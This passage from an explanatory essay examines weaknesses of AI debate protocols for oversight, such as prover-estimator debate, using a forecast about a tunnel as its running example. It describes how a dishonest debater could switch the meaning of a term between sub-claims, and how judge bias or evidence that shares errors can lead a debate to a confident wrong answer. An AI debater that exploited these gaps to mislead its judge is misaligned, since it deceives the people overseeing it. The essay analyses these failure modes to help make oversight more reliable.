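Alice could state the sub-claim as an event: "If the governments sign a treaty, digging will start by 2040." We may eventually learn whether this is true, but the judge can't answer it now. If the governments never sign, nobody will find out whether digging would have started by then.

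Alice could instead make it a claim about a probability, such as "If the governments sign a treaty, the chance that digging starts by 2040 is at least 50%." The judge can answer yes or no, but that answer is an opinion. The protocol would then work out what the judge's opinions imply about the main question. That could be useful, because people often fail to combine their own beliefs correctly. But the protocol would guarantee only that Alice's answer agrees with those opinions, not that it correctly predicts what will happen.

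Allowing the judge to be uncertain doesn't solve this. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a version in which the judge's answers can vary. One debater predicts the probability that the judge will say yes, and the protocol tests the prediction by asking the judge repeatedly. If people in the judge's position say yes six times out of ten, the right prediction is 60%. That 60% measures how often they expect digging to start, which may be very different from how often digging actually starts after a treaty.

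Systematic errors by the judge would carry over into the debate's result. A reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what would happen if people always found cheerful claims probable and gloomy ones improbable. Irving answered that debate is a way to speed up a much larger process, in which people would judge every branch of the argument. If their judgments are biased, that full process can give the wrong answer too. In a forecast, a judge who slightly overestimates how likely each step of a large project is would be wrong in the same direction each time, and debating more branches wouldn't correct this.

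Ambiguous wording is another weakness. Buhl and colleagues note that a debater could define a term differently in different sub-claims, and that a judge who sees only the last sub-claim might miss the change. Prover-estimator debate lacks the cross-examination that guarded against this in the physics debates, so Alice could switch between two meanings of "treaty".

The rule for combining sub-claims must also give the right main answer whenever all the sub-answers are right. "Trains run by 2050 if all ten steps happen" does this as long as the list includes every step and there is no other route. Sampling can't test either assumption, because Bob can only pick from the sub-claims Alice has listed. The judge has to accept the rule before the debate begins.

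In a vote over present evidence, by contrast, the judge may be able to check all 99 pieces, but 66 true signs of progress don't guarantee that trains will run. The debate could reliably settle whether most of the listed evidence favors the tunnel. Turning that result into a forecast for 2050 would still require a judgment that neither theorem covers.

### Replacing a chain with many lines of evidence

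In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a way to make unstable arguments stable. If each question for the judge has enough independent pieces of supporting evidence, the debaters can replace that question with a majority vote over those pieces. The method comes from John von Neumann, who used it to design reliable machines from unreliable parts.

Voting works very well when errors are independent. If each of 99 pieces of evidence is right two-thirds of the time, the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time. Alice might try this by replacing her ten steps with 99 indicators, such as base rates from different kinds of project, engineers' reports, budget plans and expert forecasts.

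But these indicators would probably share assumptions. Several base rates may come from the same list of tunnels, and the experts may have read the same engineers' reports. Suppose all 99 indicators rely on one assumption, which has an 80% chance of being true. If it is true, each indicator is right 75% of the time, and if it is false, only a third of the time. Each one is still right two-thirds of the time overall:

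0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.33 = 0.67

However, the majority is now right only about 80% of the time, because it is almost always right when the assumption is true and almost always wrong when it isn't. Adding a thousand more indicators of the same kind wouldn't help.

A judge who saw only that 66 of 99 indicators agreed would struggle to tell the two situations apart. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol doesn't check independence and that someone has to establish it by other means. Safety also depends on independence if the debaters use voting to make an argument stable, because a vote over evidence with shared errors can give a confident wrong answer. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether a person given three pieces of evidence can tell if they are independent.

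Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the safety case sketch, proposed a test in the comments on the team's post. Debaters who can see a textbook would argue, before a judge who can't, about whether the book uses one theorem to prove another. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau was unsure what would count as independent evidence on that question. Long-range forecasts often depend on similar judgments, such as which past projects a new one most resembles.

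A chain at least shows how its parts depend on one another, because each step assumes the earlier ones. Turning the chain into a vote can hide that dependence. For example, a treaty, a budget and a building contract might look like separate signs of progress when all three depend on the same government staying in power.

Bob can state a shared assumption as a separate sub-claim. The rule then becomes "the assumption must hold, and so must most of the evidence". The assumption needs a weight of 1 because its failure alone would change the conclusion, and the 66 indicators keep their total weight of 3.9. So ρ rises only to 4.9, and Bob picks the assumption in about one debate in five. Checking the assumption this way takes little extra work if Bob can identify it and the judge can answer it. A judge can check today whether a set of base rates all come from one list, but not whether governments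 will finance tunnels in the 2040s as they did in the 2010s, because that is another long-range forecast.
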